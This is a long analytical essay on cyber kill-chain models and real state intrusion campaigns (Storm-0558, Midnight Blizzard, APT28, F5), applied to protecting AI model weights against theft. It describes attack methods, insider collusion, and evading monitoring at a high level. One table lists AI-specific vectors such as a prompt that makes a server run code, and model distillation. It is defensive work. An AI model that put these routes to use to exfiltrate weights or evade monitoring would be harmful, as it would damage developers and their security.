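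The third email, on 23 March, had the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup". The sender, the recipients and the type of file were all new, and the attachment exploited a zero-day in PowerPoint. But the intruder sent it through the same internet address as the second email and packed the file by the same method. The back door and the server that controlled it were also the same. The defenders stopped the email at delivery, 50 days before Microsoft released a patch for the flaw.

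A company that rated its vectors one at a time would probably have considered itself defenceless against this zero-day. Lockheed Martin stopped the attack without knowing about the flaw, because the rest of the intrusion was familiar. This is good evidence that an intruder with a new exploit may still reuse familiar steps. It is weaker evidence that defenders can generally keep up with intruders, since it covers only three attempts by one intruder, which the defenders chose from their own records. Those records could not include attempts that nobody at Lockheed Martin noticed, and an intruder who had also changed the server and the back door might have got through.

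Hutchins and colleagues also propose counting the phases at which a company could have stopped each attempt. In their example, the defenders stop all three attempts in a seven-month campaign, but the second gets past the detection and blocking that had worked against the first. Recording only whether each attempt was stopped would count three successes without showing how narrow the second was.

### Too much in the last phase

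The seven phases describe the break-in closely and everything afterwards loosely. The intrusion at the invented company in the first section, which began with a stolen password, shows the problem:

| Step | Lockheed Martin phase | More specific name |
|---|---|---|
| A deceptive email yields a password for the shared machine | Delivery and exploitation | Social engineering |
| A flaw there gives the attacker administrator rights | Actions on objectives | Privilege escalation |
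| The attacker reads the service account's credentials | Actions on objectives | Credential access |
| The service account opens the weight storage | Actions on objectives | Lateral movement, then collection |
| The weights leave over the backup link | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |

Four of the five steps are in the last phase, including all the steps where the company could still protect the weights after losing the password. The installation and command-and-control phases may never happen, because an attacker with a working login may not need a back door. Microsoft also notes that attackers no longer follow every phase.

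The kill-chain model fits insiders even less well. Malone's *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency* quotes the security specialist Patrick Reidy, who called the model excellent for external attacks but said it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". An employee who is already allowed to read the weights starts close to the end of the chain. Even a perfect defence at delivery has no effect on this attacker, so the company can break the chain only in the phases that remain.

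### The Unified Kill Chain

Paul Pols developed a more detailed model, the Unified Kill Chain, in a 2017 master's thesis at Leiden University and later set it out in a white paper. Pols was a technical lead in a team of ethical hackers at the Dutch security company Fox-IT, according to BSidesLV's *Paul Pols*. The model has 18 phases in three groups, which Packt's *The Unified Kill Chain* calls initial foothold, network propagation and action on objectives.

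| Group | Phase | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Initial foothold | Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets |
| | Resource development | Prepares tools and infrastructure |
| | Delivery | Gets a malicious file or device to the target |
| | Social engineering | Manipulates people into unsafe actions |
| | Exploitation | Uses a flaw, often to run code |
| | Persistence | Secures lasting access |
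| | Defence evasion | Avoids detection and other defences |
| | Command and control | Communicates with the machines under control |
| Network propagation | Pivoting | Uses one machine to reach others that were out of reach |
| | Discovery | Learns how the network is built and what is on it |
| | Privilege escalation | Gains more rights on a system |
| | Execution | Runs code on a local or remote machine |
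| | Credential access | Obtains passwords, keys or other credentials |
| | Lateral movement | Takes over further machines or accounts |
| Action on objectives | Collection | Gathers the data |
| | Exfiltration | Removes the data from the network |
| | Impact | Manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data |
| | Objectives | Achieves the wider purpose of the attack |

Pols combined Lockheed Martin's model with several extensions of it, including Malone's, and with the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Ten of the original 18 phases share their names with ATT&CK tactics, including most of the steps inside the network. Two phases have since changed names, from weaponisation to resource development and from target manipulation to impact.

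*Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks* drew its cases from Fox-IT's red-team exercises, in which the company's own hackers attacked clients with their consent, and from the public record of attacks by Fancy Bear. Western governments attribute this group, also known as APT28, to Russian military intelligence. The cases included behaviour inside networks that Lockheed Martin's model hardly distinguishes. Pols used them to revise the thesis's own model as well as to test it, so a good fit is to be expected. *From Moonlight Maze to Solarwinds* (Hönö, 2023) later used Pols's model to study Fancy Bear and two other groups connected to Russia. This shows that other analysts can describe intrusions with the model, but it does not show that defenders who use it stop more of them.

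Pols did not expect every attack to go through all 18 phases in order. Attackers can skip, repeat or reorder phases. For example, an intruder may repeat discovery, credential access and lateral movement for every machine on the way to the weights.

The Unified Kill Chain permits almost any sequence of phases, which makes it more realistic but lets defenders infer less from the order. Under Lockheed Martin's model, defenders who find a back door can infer an earlier delivery, whereas under the Unified Kill Chain, lateral movement implies only that the intruder already had some kind of access, perhaps as an employee. The Unified Kill Chain can also hardly be wrong about the sequence, since almost any sequence fits it. Its 18 phases are most useful as a list of things to look for, in their usual order.

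### ATT&CK has goals without a fixed order

ATT&CK groups attackers' techniques by the goals they serve, called tactics. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action. People often draw the tactics as a row of columns that starts with an attacker's entry and ends with the damage, which makes ATT&CK easy to mistake for another kill chain. But MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that maintains the catalogue, treats tactics as tags, and one technique can have several. Scheduling a program to run automatically, for instance, can give an intruder both persistence and more privileges, so it has no single place in a sequence.

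Maidens (2024), in *MITRE Open CTI Contribution to Cyber Situational Awareness*, points out that ATT&CK does not record the order of steps in specific attacks. ATT&CK's pages on known groups list the techniques each group has used, so an analyst can learn that a group steals credentials and moves laterally, but must read the incident reports to find out which came first.

MITRE has also changed the tactics as its view of attackers changed. The first public version, in 2015, had nine tactics and 96 techniques. Collection was originally part of exfiltration, but MITRE separated the two because intruders often gather data at one time and place and remove it at another, which gives defenders two chances to notice. The distinction is useful for model weights because copying terabytes to a staging server leaves different traces from sending them off-site.

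Strom and colleagues argue that high-level models such as Lockheed Martin's are poor at showing how one action relates to another. ATT&CK only partly solves this. They write that each entry for privilege escalation must record the permissions an attacker needs beforehand and those gained afterwards. An attack graph needs this information to join two steps, but ATT&CK requires it only for this tactic. They also warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, because covering every technique is unrealistic and many techniques are ordinary administrative actions.

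### Where RAND's vectors fall

RAND's nine categories group vectors by kind of attack. The table below places them in the Unified Kill Chain by what each vector mainly gives the attacker.

| RAND category | Main phases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Resource development, exploitation, privilege escalation, execution | A stock of zero-days, or a flaw in old software |
| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering, privilege escalation, credential access, lateral movement | A password found in published code |
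| Undermining the access control system | Exploitation, privilege escalation, credential access | A forged login token |
| Bypassing the primary security system | Exploitation, collection | A second, poorly guarded copy of the weights |
| AI-specific vectors | Delivery, execution, collection, exfiltration | A prompt that makes a server run code |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Pivoting, collection, exfiltration | A way into an air-gapped network |
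| Physical access | Delivery, collection, exfiltration | A device planted in an office |
| Supply chain | Delivery, collection | A supplier that already holds the information |
| Human intelligence | Social engineering, collection, exfiltration | A bribed employee |

Some of these placements are debatable. A planted device that provides remote control, for example, covers part of command and control as well as delivery. Model distillation, one of the AI-specific vectors, barely fits the kill chain, because an attacker can collect the model's answers as an ordinary customer without entering the network.

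Seven phases have no vector of their own: reconnaissance, persistence, defence evasion, command and control, discovery, impact and objectives. The last two matter little here, since a thief need not damage anything and RAND takes the objective as given. The other five are a deliberate gap, because RAND describes its vectors as a subset of a broader kill chain, limited to actions that directly help the attacker reach, access and remove the weights. Defence evasion, for example, does not bring an intruder closer to the weights, but without it the intruder may not have time to copy them.

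Defenders also have good opportunities to detect an intruder during these five phases, because the intruder has to search the network, contact machines and leave something behind in order to return. If a company planned its defences only from the 38 vectors, nothing on that list would prompt it to look for this activity.

RAND's security levels fill much of the gap. SL3 includes decoy systems, which can catch an intruder during discovery, and frequent searches for signs of an existing compromise, which can uncover persistence. SL4 adds limits on how the weight storage can communicate, which hinder command and control, and hardware protection for the monitoring logs, so that an intruder cannot simply erase the evidence. RAND also tells companies to treat details of the weight security system as sensitive, which makes reconnaissance harder.

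### One intrusion at a time

A kill chain describes the steps of one intrusion in order, so it does not show how many alternatives the intruder had. Suppose the invented company with eight routes to its weights investigates a theft that went from an employee's laptop to the research cluster. A good reconstruction would identify several places to break that chain, but it would leave out the vendor account, which this intruder never used.

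A kill chain also doesn't include the cost of each attack. A company that breaks one chain may close an expensive route and leave a much cheaper one open, as in the attack tree for the weights. Hutchins and colleagues leave the intruder's costs and benefits to further research.

*Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling* describes a method by McQueen and colleagues with five fixed stages, from reconnaissance to damage. They estimated how long an attacker would need for each step to find the weakest links, but they had to put the stages into a graph to do this.

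A simpler way to combine the two is to check each reconstructed intrusion, including the failed ones, against the developer's attack graph. If the intruder took a step that the graph lacks, the developer should add it and look for other routes that use the same step.

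## Where do linear kill chains fail against persistent state attackers?

Lockheed Martin's kill chain describes an intrusion as a single attempt that starts outside the network and ends with an objective. This makes it easy to decide when the intrusion began, when it ended and whose network it took place on, as anyone reconstructing it must. The model often roughly fits criminals who want money quickly, but it often does not fit persistent state attackers, which are government-backed groups that pursue the same target for months or years and return after being removed.

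The linear model assumes that an intrusion has one beginning and one end, that it happens on the victim's own network, that breaking a phase forces the attacker to start over, and that each intrusion serves one objective. Recent state campaigns contradict all four assumptions, though some more clearly than others.

### One beginning and one end

In late November 2023, a group got into an old Microsoft test account by password spraying, trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Microsoft detected the intrusion about seven weeks later, on 12 January 2024, and attributed it to Midnight Blizzard, a group backed by the Russian state (Microsoft, 2024). The test account's permissions had let the group read the email of some senior managers and of security and legal staff. A week after detecting the intrusion, Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached any source code.

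A kill chain drawn that week would have ended with the theft of the mail and Microsoft's discovery of it, leaving out what the group did next. In March Microsoft reported that the group was using information from the stolen mail to gain, or try to gain, further access. It had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of its activity, such as password spraying, was up to ten times as heavy in February as in January.

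The start of an intrusion can be just as hard to establish. In May and June 2023, a group called Storm-0558, which investigators connect to the Chinese government, used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. Microsoft's login system signs a digital pass, called a token, for each user who logs in, so anyone with the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

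Microsoft suspects a connection with an earlier intrusion, in which Storm-0558 used an engineer's account to enter the corporate network between April and August 2021. The engineer had come to Microsoft when it bought a smaller company, Affirmed Networks. Microsoft believes that the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. It gave the Board no specific evidence that this led to the theft of the key, but the answer makes a large difference to the length of the intrusion:

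| Where the count starts | Time until the State Department noticed in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| First known access to the mailboxes, 15 May 2023 | One month |
| Entry into Microsoft's corporate network, April 2021 | 26 months |
| Compromise of the engineer's device, before the purchase in April 2020 | More than three years |

The Board heard that access may have begun before the date in May, because Microsoft had based that date on logs it normally keeps for 30 days.

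Criminal intrusions can also have two beginnings, when one group breaks in and another takes over. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, found that 30 per cent of ransomware cases in 2025 started from an earlier compromise. The median time between the first access and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so a defender who sees only a minor infection may have little time before a more dangerous intruder arrives.

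### The victim's own network

Storm-0558 read the State Department's mail without having to break into its network, because Microsoft hosted the mailboxes and accepted the forged tokens. The key used to forge them should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts too. Both weaknesses were at Microsoft, not at the customers whose mail the group read. The group downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

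For the State Department, most of the kill chain was missing. It had no malicious attachment to block and no back door to find, but it could notice somebody reading the mail. Its security staff detected unusual access on 15 June, and an alert they had written went off several times the next day. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had bought that licence.

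The 2025 theft at F5, an American company whose BIG-IP products manage network traffic for large organisations, raises the same problem in a different form. F5 reported that an intruder had "long-term, persistent access" to systems including the one where it develops BIG-IP, and it attributed the intrusion to a state without naming one. F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025 and delayed the announcement at the request of the US Department of Justice, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025).

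The intruder took part of F5's BIG-IP source code and information about vulnerabilities. *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), from FedRAMP, the American programme that approves cloud services for government use, quotes a warning that the code could give the intruder a technical advantage. The exfiltration phase at F5 could therefore be the weaponisation phase of later intrusions at its customers, who include 85 per cent of the Fortune 500. A Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2025) reports that the intruders got into F5 through BIG-IP itself in 2023.

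The mail that Midnight Blizzard stole also put other organisations at risk, because some of it was correspondence with federal agencies and some messages contained login details. CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024) ordered the affected agencies to work out what the group had taken and to reset any exposed credentials by 30 April 2024. The group could already be several steps into an intrusion against an agency before it entered that agency's network.

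An AI developer has the same exposure through its suppliers. In the hypothetical company with eight routes to its weights, the vendor account leads directly to the inference servers. If an intruder takes over that account on the vendor's network, the developer's records will start in the middle of the chain, with a login that looks legitimate.

### Breaking a phase without forcing a restart

Hutchins and colleagues' claim that a single mitigation breaks the chain is least convincing once an intruder has a reliable way to stay. BRICKSTORM is a back door that intruders install on network appliances and other equipment that cannot run the usual security software. Google and Mandiant linked it to a group they call UNC5221, according to SecurityWeek, and Mandiant suspects a connection with China. People familiar with the F5 case told Bloomberg that the intruders there had used BRICKSTORM.

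Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots and the standard clean-up after an intrusion. In September 2025, CISA warned that an advanced attacker, which it did not link to any state, had exploited zero-days in Cisco security appliances and kept its access through reboots and system upgrades. In these cases, a defender can break the chain at several earlier phases and still have the intruder in the network.

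Patching has the same weakness. Kutscher estimates that attackers now begin to exploit a flaw an average of seven days before the patch comes out. Even if a company installs every patch on the day of its release, an intruder who got in a week earlier no longer needs the flaw.

Kutscher (2026) singles out groups including UNC6201 and UNC5807, which deliberately target equipment such as routers and remote-access gateways. UNC6201 also exploited a zero-day in a Dell product that recovers virtual machines. On some network devices, an intruder can read passwords and other sensitive data from passing traffic without moving on to a workstation or server, so the lateral movement that a defender is waiting for may never happen.

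How much an attacker benefits from keeping earlier gains after a failure depends on how often individual steps fail. In the earlier three-stage example, an attacker with three attempts was more than twice as likely to succeed if they kept those gains.

Still, breaking one phase sometimes forces the attacker to start over. When Microsoft disabled the stolen key in late June 2023, Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes. It also tried to forge new tokens with the disabled key. This helped investigators, because Microsoft's systems no longer used that key, so any signature made with it had to be malicious.

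The group had lost its access, but it still had the mail it had copied and knew which accounts were worth reading. Discovery had much less effect while the group could still use the key. The State Department confirmed the intrusion on 19 June, and the group got into six more of the department's accounts between 21 and 24 June.

### One intrusion, one objective

In February 2024 American government agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group they attribute to the Chinese state, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims operated infrastructure such as energy, water and transport. Many of them have little value for ordinary spying, which is partly why the agencies judged that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services during a crisis or war. If so, the intrusion could succeed for years without ever reaching "actions on objectives", because the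 group wants the access itself.

Midnight Blizzard's objectives seem to have changed. It first searched Microsoft's mail for information about itself, presumably to learn what Microsoft knew. Within a few months it was using the same stolen mail to seek access to source code and customers' systems.

Storm-0558 has a long history of stealing material that enables further intrusions. Google linked at least one entity tied to the group to the 2009 intrusions at Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 theft from RSA, a security company whose devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. Stealing a key ends an intrusion only in a narrow sense, because the key is valuable for the later intrusions it makes possible.

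An intruder at an AI developer could steal research know-how now and keep hidden access until the company has trained a better model to steal. If the developer closes its investigation once it has explained the first theft, it might leave the intruder in place for the second.

### How long do intruders stay?

Dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and its discovery, is the usual measure of persistence. Mandiant's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025:

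| Cases | Measure | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, 2024 | Median | 11 days |
| All cases, 2025 | Median | 14 days |
| Espionage, 2025 | Median | 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers (who take jobs under false identities), 2025 | Median | 122 days |
| Intrusions with BRICKSTORM | Average | 393 days |

Some intrusions last longer. According to SecurityWeek, F5's customers heard that intruders had been in the company's network for at least 12 months. If the intruders got in during 2023, as Bloomberg reported, they had 19 to 31 months before F5 found out.

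RAND's report on model weights includes a much stronger statement: "Most APTs persist for years before discovery." An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled attacker, typically a state group, who stays for a long time. Mandiant's espionage cases do not support this statement, since half of them lasted about four months or less. Even in BRICKSTORM, a campaign Mandiant highlights for its unusual persistence, the average was just over a year.

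For its statement, RAND cites *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which instead measured how long zero-day exploits survive. The study covered more than 200 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. An exploit and the flaw behind it survived for 6.9 years on average after the group first discovered the flaw. A quarter did not last 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

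Ablon and Bogart's figures measure the lifetime of a tool, while RAND's claim is about how long intruders remain inside. An intruder can use one long-lived tool for many short intrusions, or stay for years with a stolen password and no zero-day. Ablon and Bogart distinguish exploits, which provide the initial access, from implants, which maintain it. Their figures are still good evidence that a state can keep a way into well-patched systems for years.

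RAND's claim could still be true, because dwell times are available only for intrusions that somebody has discovered. Suppose a state group starts ten intrusions a year, and victims discover five of them after four months and the other five after four years. During the first four years, every discovered intrusion will have lasted four months, so the published median will be four months.

Once the programme has run for longer, about 20 slow intrusions will be in progress on any given day (five start each year and each lasts four years), compared with fewer than two fast ones. More than 90 per cent of the intruders in networks that day will therefore stay for years, although only half of all intrusions last that long. RAND's sentence could be true of the intruders inside networks now but not of the average intrusion. The figures would also leave out intrusions that nobody ever discovers.

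Several other effects distort the published numbers:

- **Missing logs.** Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. If they discover an intruder after 393 days, records of the first 303 are gone, and without other traces the measured dwell time is only a minimum.
- **Attackers who announce themselves.** In 44 per cent of ransomware cases the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker, who wanted to be paid. Spies have no such reason to end their own dwell time, so a median that mixes the two says little about spies.
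- **A changing mix of cases.** Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, twice the share of the year before. Mandiant thinks this and the North Korean cases probably explain the shift towards longer dwell times. The rise in the overall median from 11 to 14 days therefore doesn't show that any one kind of intruder has become better at hiding.
- **Searches for a particular back door.** When many companies look for BRICKSTORM at once, they are more likely to find long-running intrusions, since short ones may already be over. But the search also cuts those intrusions short, so it is unclear whether the average of 393 days is too high or too low.

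Detection can depend on a single victim. The State Department discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion through an extra log it had paid for. Without that log, the intrusion might have gone undetected for far longer, or might not have entered the statistics.

Dwell time also ends at discovery, so using it as a measure means assuming that an intrusion has a single end. Midnight Blizzard's dwell time at Microsoft was about seven weeks, but the group was still using the stolen mail at least two months after discovery.

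For a developer that slows outgoing data to protect its weights, long intrusions matter more than the median one. Stealing a 1.56-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3, takes 122 days at about 13 gigabytes a day. To make the theft take longer than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, the developer would have to keep hidden outgoing traffic below about 4 gigabytes a day.

### What kill chains still get right

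Proponents of kill chains can fairly object that much of this criticism applies to the diagram and not to how analysts use it. Hutchins and colleagues compared repeated intrusion attempts over weeks and months. Pols's Unified Kill Chain lets analysts repeat or skip phases, so credential access can come after exfiltration, as it did in the Midnight Blizzard intrusion.

The Storm-0558 case also supports the argument of Hutchins and colleagues that persistence has drawbacks for the attacker. The group had previously used more sophisticated hidden networks. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption forced the group to use simpler infrastructure in 2023, which investigators could identify more easily.

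Attackers also have no substitute for some phases of an intrusion. CISA recreated most of the 2023 intrusion and concluded that the group could not have read the mail in this way without leaving entries in the detailed mailbox log. A defender with that log could catch the intruder without knowing about the stolen key. Something similar may be true of model weights, because a remote thief has to read them and move a very large file, however the intrusion began.

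Repeating the phases of a kill chain does not show what an intruder gained in one pass and used in the next. Hutchins and colleagues link attempts by shared tools, addresses and methods, which helps to establish that the same intruder has returned. Those links would not show that the intruder got into a particular system with a password from a stolen email. Adding "credential access" a second time in the Unified Kill Chain would not show this either, unless the analyst also recorded where the password came from. The victim needs to know that source to decide what to change.

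### Models with loops and branches

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) instead takes a single event as its basic unit. In each event, an adversary uses a capability, such as a stolen password, over some infrastructure, such as a rented server, against a victim. These four elements are the corners of the diamond.

An activity thread joins events with arrows wherever one made another possible. Each arrow records what the earlier event provided, how confident the analyst is, and whether the connection is actual or hypothetical. An event can lead to several others, and arrows can run from one victim to another. The Midnight Blizzard case could look like this:

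| Event | Victim | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Password spraying, late November 2023 | Microsoft | A test account that could open some corporate mailboxes |
| 2. Theft of mail, before 12 January 2024 | Microsoft | Passwords and other secrets, some of them shared with customers |
| 3a. Use of the stolen information, reported in March | Microsoft | Access to some source code repositories and internal systems |
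| 3b. Use or attempted use of login details, reported by CISA in April | Microsoft's customers | Possible access to their systems |

Events 3a and 3b both start from the stolen mail, so the thread branches there. A repeated phase becomes a new event, so the analyst doesn't have to draw the attacker going backwards. The notation can also show where evidence is missing. For Storm-0558, an analyst can draw a hypothetical, low-confidence arrow from the 2021 intrusion to the theft of the key. In a linear chain, it is easy to mistake a phase that investigators cannot explain for one that did not happen.

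A thread can be no more accurate than the evidence that its victims share. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that Storm-0558 had entered the department's mail on 21 June 2023, but logs later showed access on 6 June. The department could not check earlier activity itself because it had not paid for the detailed log. Any thread based on the 21 June date would have put events in the wrong order.

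Threads also leave out the routes that the intruder did not take. Caltagirone and colleagues therefore suggest laying them over an attack graph, which shows the routes an intruder could take. They call the result an activity-attack graph. In the company with eight routes, staff could mark a real intruder's path through the build system, close one connection, and see which routes remain. They could also give more weight to steps that intruders seem to prefer.

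This combination best addresses the failures described above, but like any attack graph it depends on complete data, and that dependence is why MulVAL failed. A developer would need to extend the graph into its suppliers' networks, which it usually has no right to scan. The weights would also come only from detected intrusions, so a quiet route that state groups use regularly could appear in the graph as never used.

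ATT&CK lists techniques but not the order in which they occur in a specific attack. Attack Flow, a format from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lets analysts connect techniques to show which one led to which. The format includes AND and OR operators, conditions with separate branches for true and false, and the assets that each action affects. The files are machine-readable, so organisations can exchange flows and compare how different groups combine the same techniques.

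A flow normally describes one incident or campaign and, like an activity thread, doesn't show everything else the attacker could have done. It also doesn't estimate what the attack cost or how likely it was to succeed. Flows are commonly based on public reports, which often omit the steps defenders most want to know about. For example, nobody could fill in how Storm-0558 obtained its key.

Attack Flow also takes its vocabulary from ATT&CK, which mainly covers what attackers do on computers and networks. An analyst can describe a bribed technician or a stolen disk in free text, but software that compares flows by technique would have no standard entry for either.

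## How do intruders combine insiders, physical access and remote hacking?

Attackers combine these methods because each one gets past obstacles that stop the others. An insider can supply a login, open a door or tell the attackers what the company has noticed. Someone near the target can reach a wireless network or device that can't be reached from the internet. Hackers abroad can then use that access for months, on many machines and with little risk of arrest. In the invented attack tree for the weights, the cheapest route also combined methods.

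Much of the public evidence comes from criminal charges, which are accusations, not court findings. Charges also cover only operations that somebody discovered.

### Employees who helped the hackers

In 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese intelligence officers, a team of hackers and two company employees over intrusions at aerospace firms between 2010 and 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* describes the main goal as stealing the technology of an airliner engine that a French manufacturer was developing with an American partner. Both employees worked in the French manufacturer's office in Suzhou, China.

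| Date | Stage | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2014 | Foothold | One employee infected a company computer with malware that an intelligence officer had supplied |
| 26 February 2014 | Detection | Foreign law enforcement told the company about malware on its systems |
| The same day | Warning | The office's head of IT and security passed the news to the group |
| The same day | Evasion | The group had an internet domain deleted that connected the malware to one of its accounts |

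The first employee gave the hackers access. The second, who was responsible for responding to the intrusion, was also working for them and warned them within a day of the company detecting it. The warning was valuable to the hackers, but RAND would not count it as an attack vector because it did not bring anybody closer to the engine designs.

How much the group depended on insiders is less clear. The hackers also got into several American makers of engine parts, and the Department of Justice mentions no recruited employees there. The infection in Suzhou came four years into the campaign. This pattern would fit a group that recruits insiders only where hacking is difficult, but the charges do not establish that hacking had failed in Suzhou.

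### Officers who travelled to the target

Another case from 2018 shows more clearly why intruders add a physical element. Prosecutors charged seven officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over intrusions at anti-doping bodies and other organisations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the group began remotely, with deceptive emails. If these produced no logins, or only logins with too few access rights, a team flew to where the victims were, broke into the Wi-Fi they used, and handed the access to colleagues in Russia.

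An operation in Switzerland in September 2016 had these stages:

1. **Proximity.** Two officers travelled to Lausanne, where the World Anti-Doping Agency was holding a conference, and compromised the Wi-Fi of a hotel that hosted it.
2. **Credentials.** Through the hotel network they reached the laptop of a senior Canadian anti-doping official and obtained the official's login.
3. **Remote access.** Other members of the group used the login to enter the Canadian agency's network.

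The officers were never near the Canadian agency's offices, so better locks and guards there would not have helped. RAND lists this vector as physical access to devices in other locations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it important for AI developers because researchers also work at home, in shared offices and at conferences.

But travel exposes the attacker. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence interrupted four of the officers in The Hague, where they were targeting the international body that monitors the ban on chemical weapons. The officers abandoned their equipment in the boot of a rental car. Data on it gave investigators evidence about at least one successful operation, by showing that somebody had used the equipment at the Canadian official's hotel in Switzerland and at a hotel in Malaysia.

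### Proximity without a person

By 2022 Fancy Bear, the GRU group also known as APT28, had found a way to get close to a target without sending anyone there. The security company Volexity discovered this while investigating an intrusion at an organisation in Washington, D.C., according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*. MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025) describes the targets as organisations and people with expertise on Ukraine.

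The group guessed passwords and tested them on the target's public services. Volexity found that some were correct, but the services also required a second proof of identity, which the target's Wi-Fi did not. To get within Wi-Fi range, the group broke into nearby organisations and looked for a computer with both a wired and a wireless connection. It controlled that computer over the internet and used its wireless connection to join the target's network with one of the passwords. TechSpot reports that the chain ran through up to three networks, and that the group tried again several times after Volexity discovered the intrusion.

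The stolen password alone no longer gave access to anything over the internet, so a company working through a list of vectors could have marked it as solved, even though it still worked on the Wi-Fi from next door. RAND lists "alternative (less secure) authentication or access schemes" as a vector, so a careful reader might have checked the Wi-Fi, but would have found it harder to foresee that someone in another country could be within range of it.

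Volexity compared the method to a close-access operation, except that "the risk of being physically identified or detained has been removed" (quoted in SecurityWeek). RAND's feasibility scores include the attacker's willingness to accept the risk, so a technique that removes the danger of arrest should raise the score for getting onto a nearby network, even if the network has not changed.

It is debatable whether this was a blended intrusion. The hackers did everything remotely, and the only physical element was where someone else's computer was. For a defender, though, the target's location mattered as much as it had in The Hague. A developer that shares an office block with companies whose security is weaker is similarly exposed, and can reduce the risk by requiring a physical key or a device certificate for its Wi-Fi.

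### A listening device at OpenAI

The clearest recent case at an AI company combines an insider with physical access. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a listening device in a conference room that executives used for confidential meetings. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that the device was plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI used its own AI models to study it and identify the employee who had allegedly planted it a few days earlier. According to the FBI, a hidden camera recorded him checking the device. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

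The employee, an engineer, had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations, and he had not entered a plea at the time of the report. ABC News mentions no allegation that he worked for a government or competitor, so he may have acted alone. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

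The microphone could have picked up research know-how, or details about where the weights are and who can open them, which would help someone else's intrusion. The engineer needed only permission to be in the building and no special rights in OpenAI's computer systems, so access controls on the weights would not have prevented this.

Developers seem to take the threat of planted staff seriously. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more. The company also warned of states and competitors putting pressure on existing staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The same article, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI separates public from private meeting rooms, Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence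 agencies for roles that monitor its own staff, and Meta keeps other employees out of the building where its Superintelligence Lab works.

### Does an insider working with a syndicate fit OC3?

The two state campaigns from 2018 belong in OC4 by RAND's description, which includes human intelligence, physical operations and legal cover. The officers in The Hague had diplomatic passports, for example. The aerospace campaign fits RAND's figures less well. Prosecutors named nine people in the conspiracy, about the size of an OC3 team, but the campaign lasted more than five years, while RAND gives an OC4 operation one year. There were probably other participants whom prosecutors could not identify. Still, a small team had a lot of time and the help of two employees, so a single scale on which people, time and access all increase together does not fit every campaign.

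OC3 has a more serious problem because RAND defines it to include both outside groups without access and insiders without much money or skill. An employee who works with a criminal syndicate combines the insider's access with the syndicate's skill, so the pair fits neither description.

There is still a good argument for keeping the pair in OC3. RAND's score of 4 for bribery means that an OC3 operation will probably gain something useful from it at an average technology company. The syndicate starts without access and buys it during the operation, within its budget. By RAND's scores, an OC3 operation is therefore likely to end up with an employee on its side.

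If so, SL3 should be able to stop the pair. RAND built SL3 from the union of the measures needed against each kind of OC3 attacker. But a measure that stops the syndicate and another that stops the employee may both fail when the two cooperate:

| SL3 measure | Syndicate alone | Employee alone | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical key at login | Blocks a stolen password | No obstacle, since the employee has a key | No obstacle |
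| Restricted software for using the weights | Hard to reach | Hard to break without technical skill | The employee can reach it and the syndicate may be able to break it |
| Monitoring for unusual behaviour | May notice an unfamiliar user | May notice clumsy copying | The employee can advise on what looks normal |
| Approval by a second person | Blocks a single stolen login | Blocks the employee | Still works, unless they also deceive or recruit the second person |

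RAND would reply that SL3 already allows for attackers with unexpected access or abilities, because they are insiders, have zero-days or have studied the system for longer than its developers have. If the employee defeats one of the two independent layers, the other should still stop the syndicate.

The reply is convincing where the second layer holds without the first. It is weaker for an employee whose job gives them access through both layers, or who administers them. RAND's wording also joins the reasons for unexpected access with "or", so a company could pass by testing its system against an insider and against skilled outsiders separately, without testing it against both together. SL3 already calls for an elite outside test team, tests of insider threats and break-in tests of the buildings. A company could close much of the gap by combining these into one exercise in which a cooperating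 employee helps the testers.

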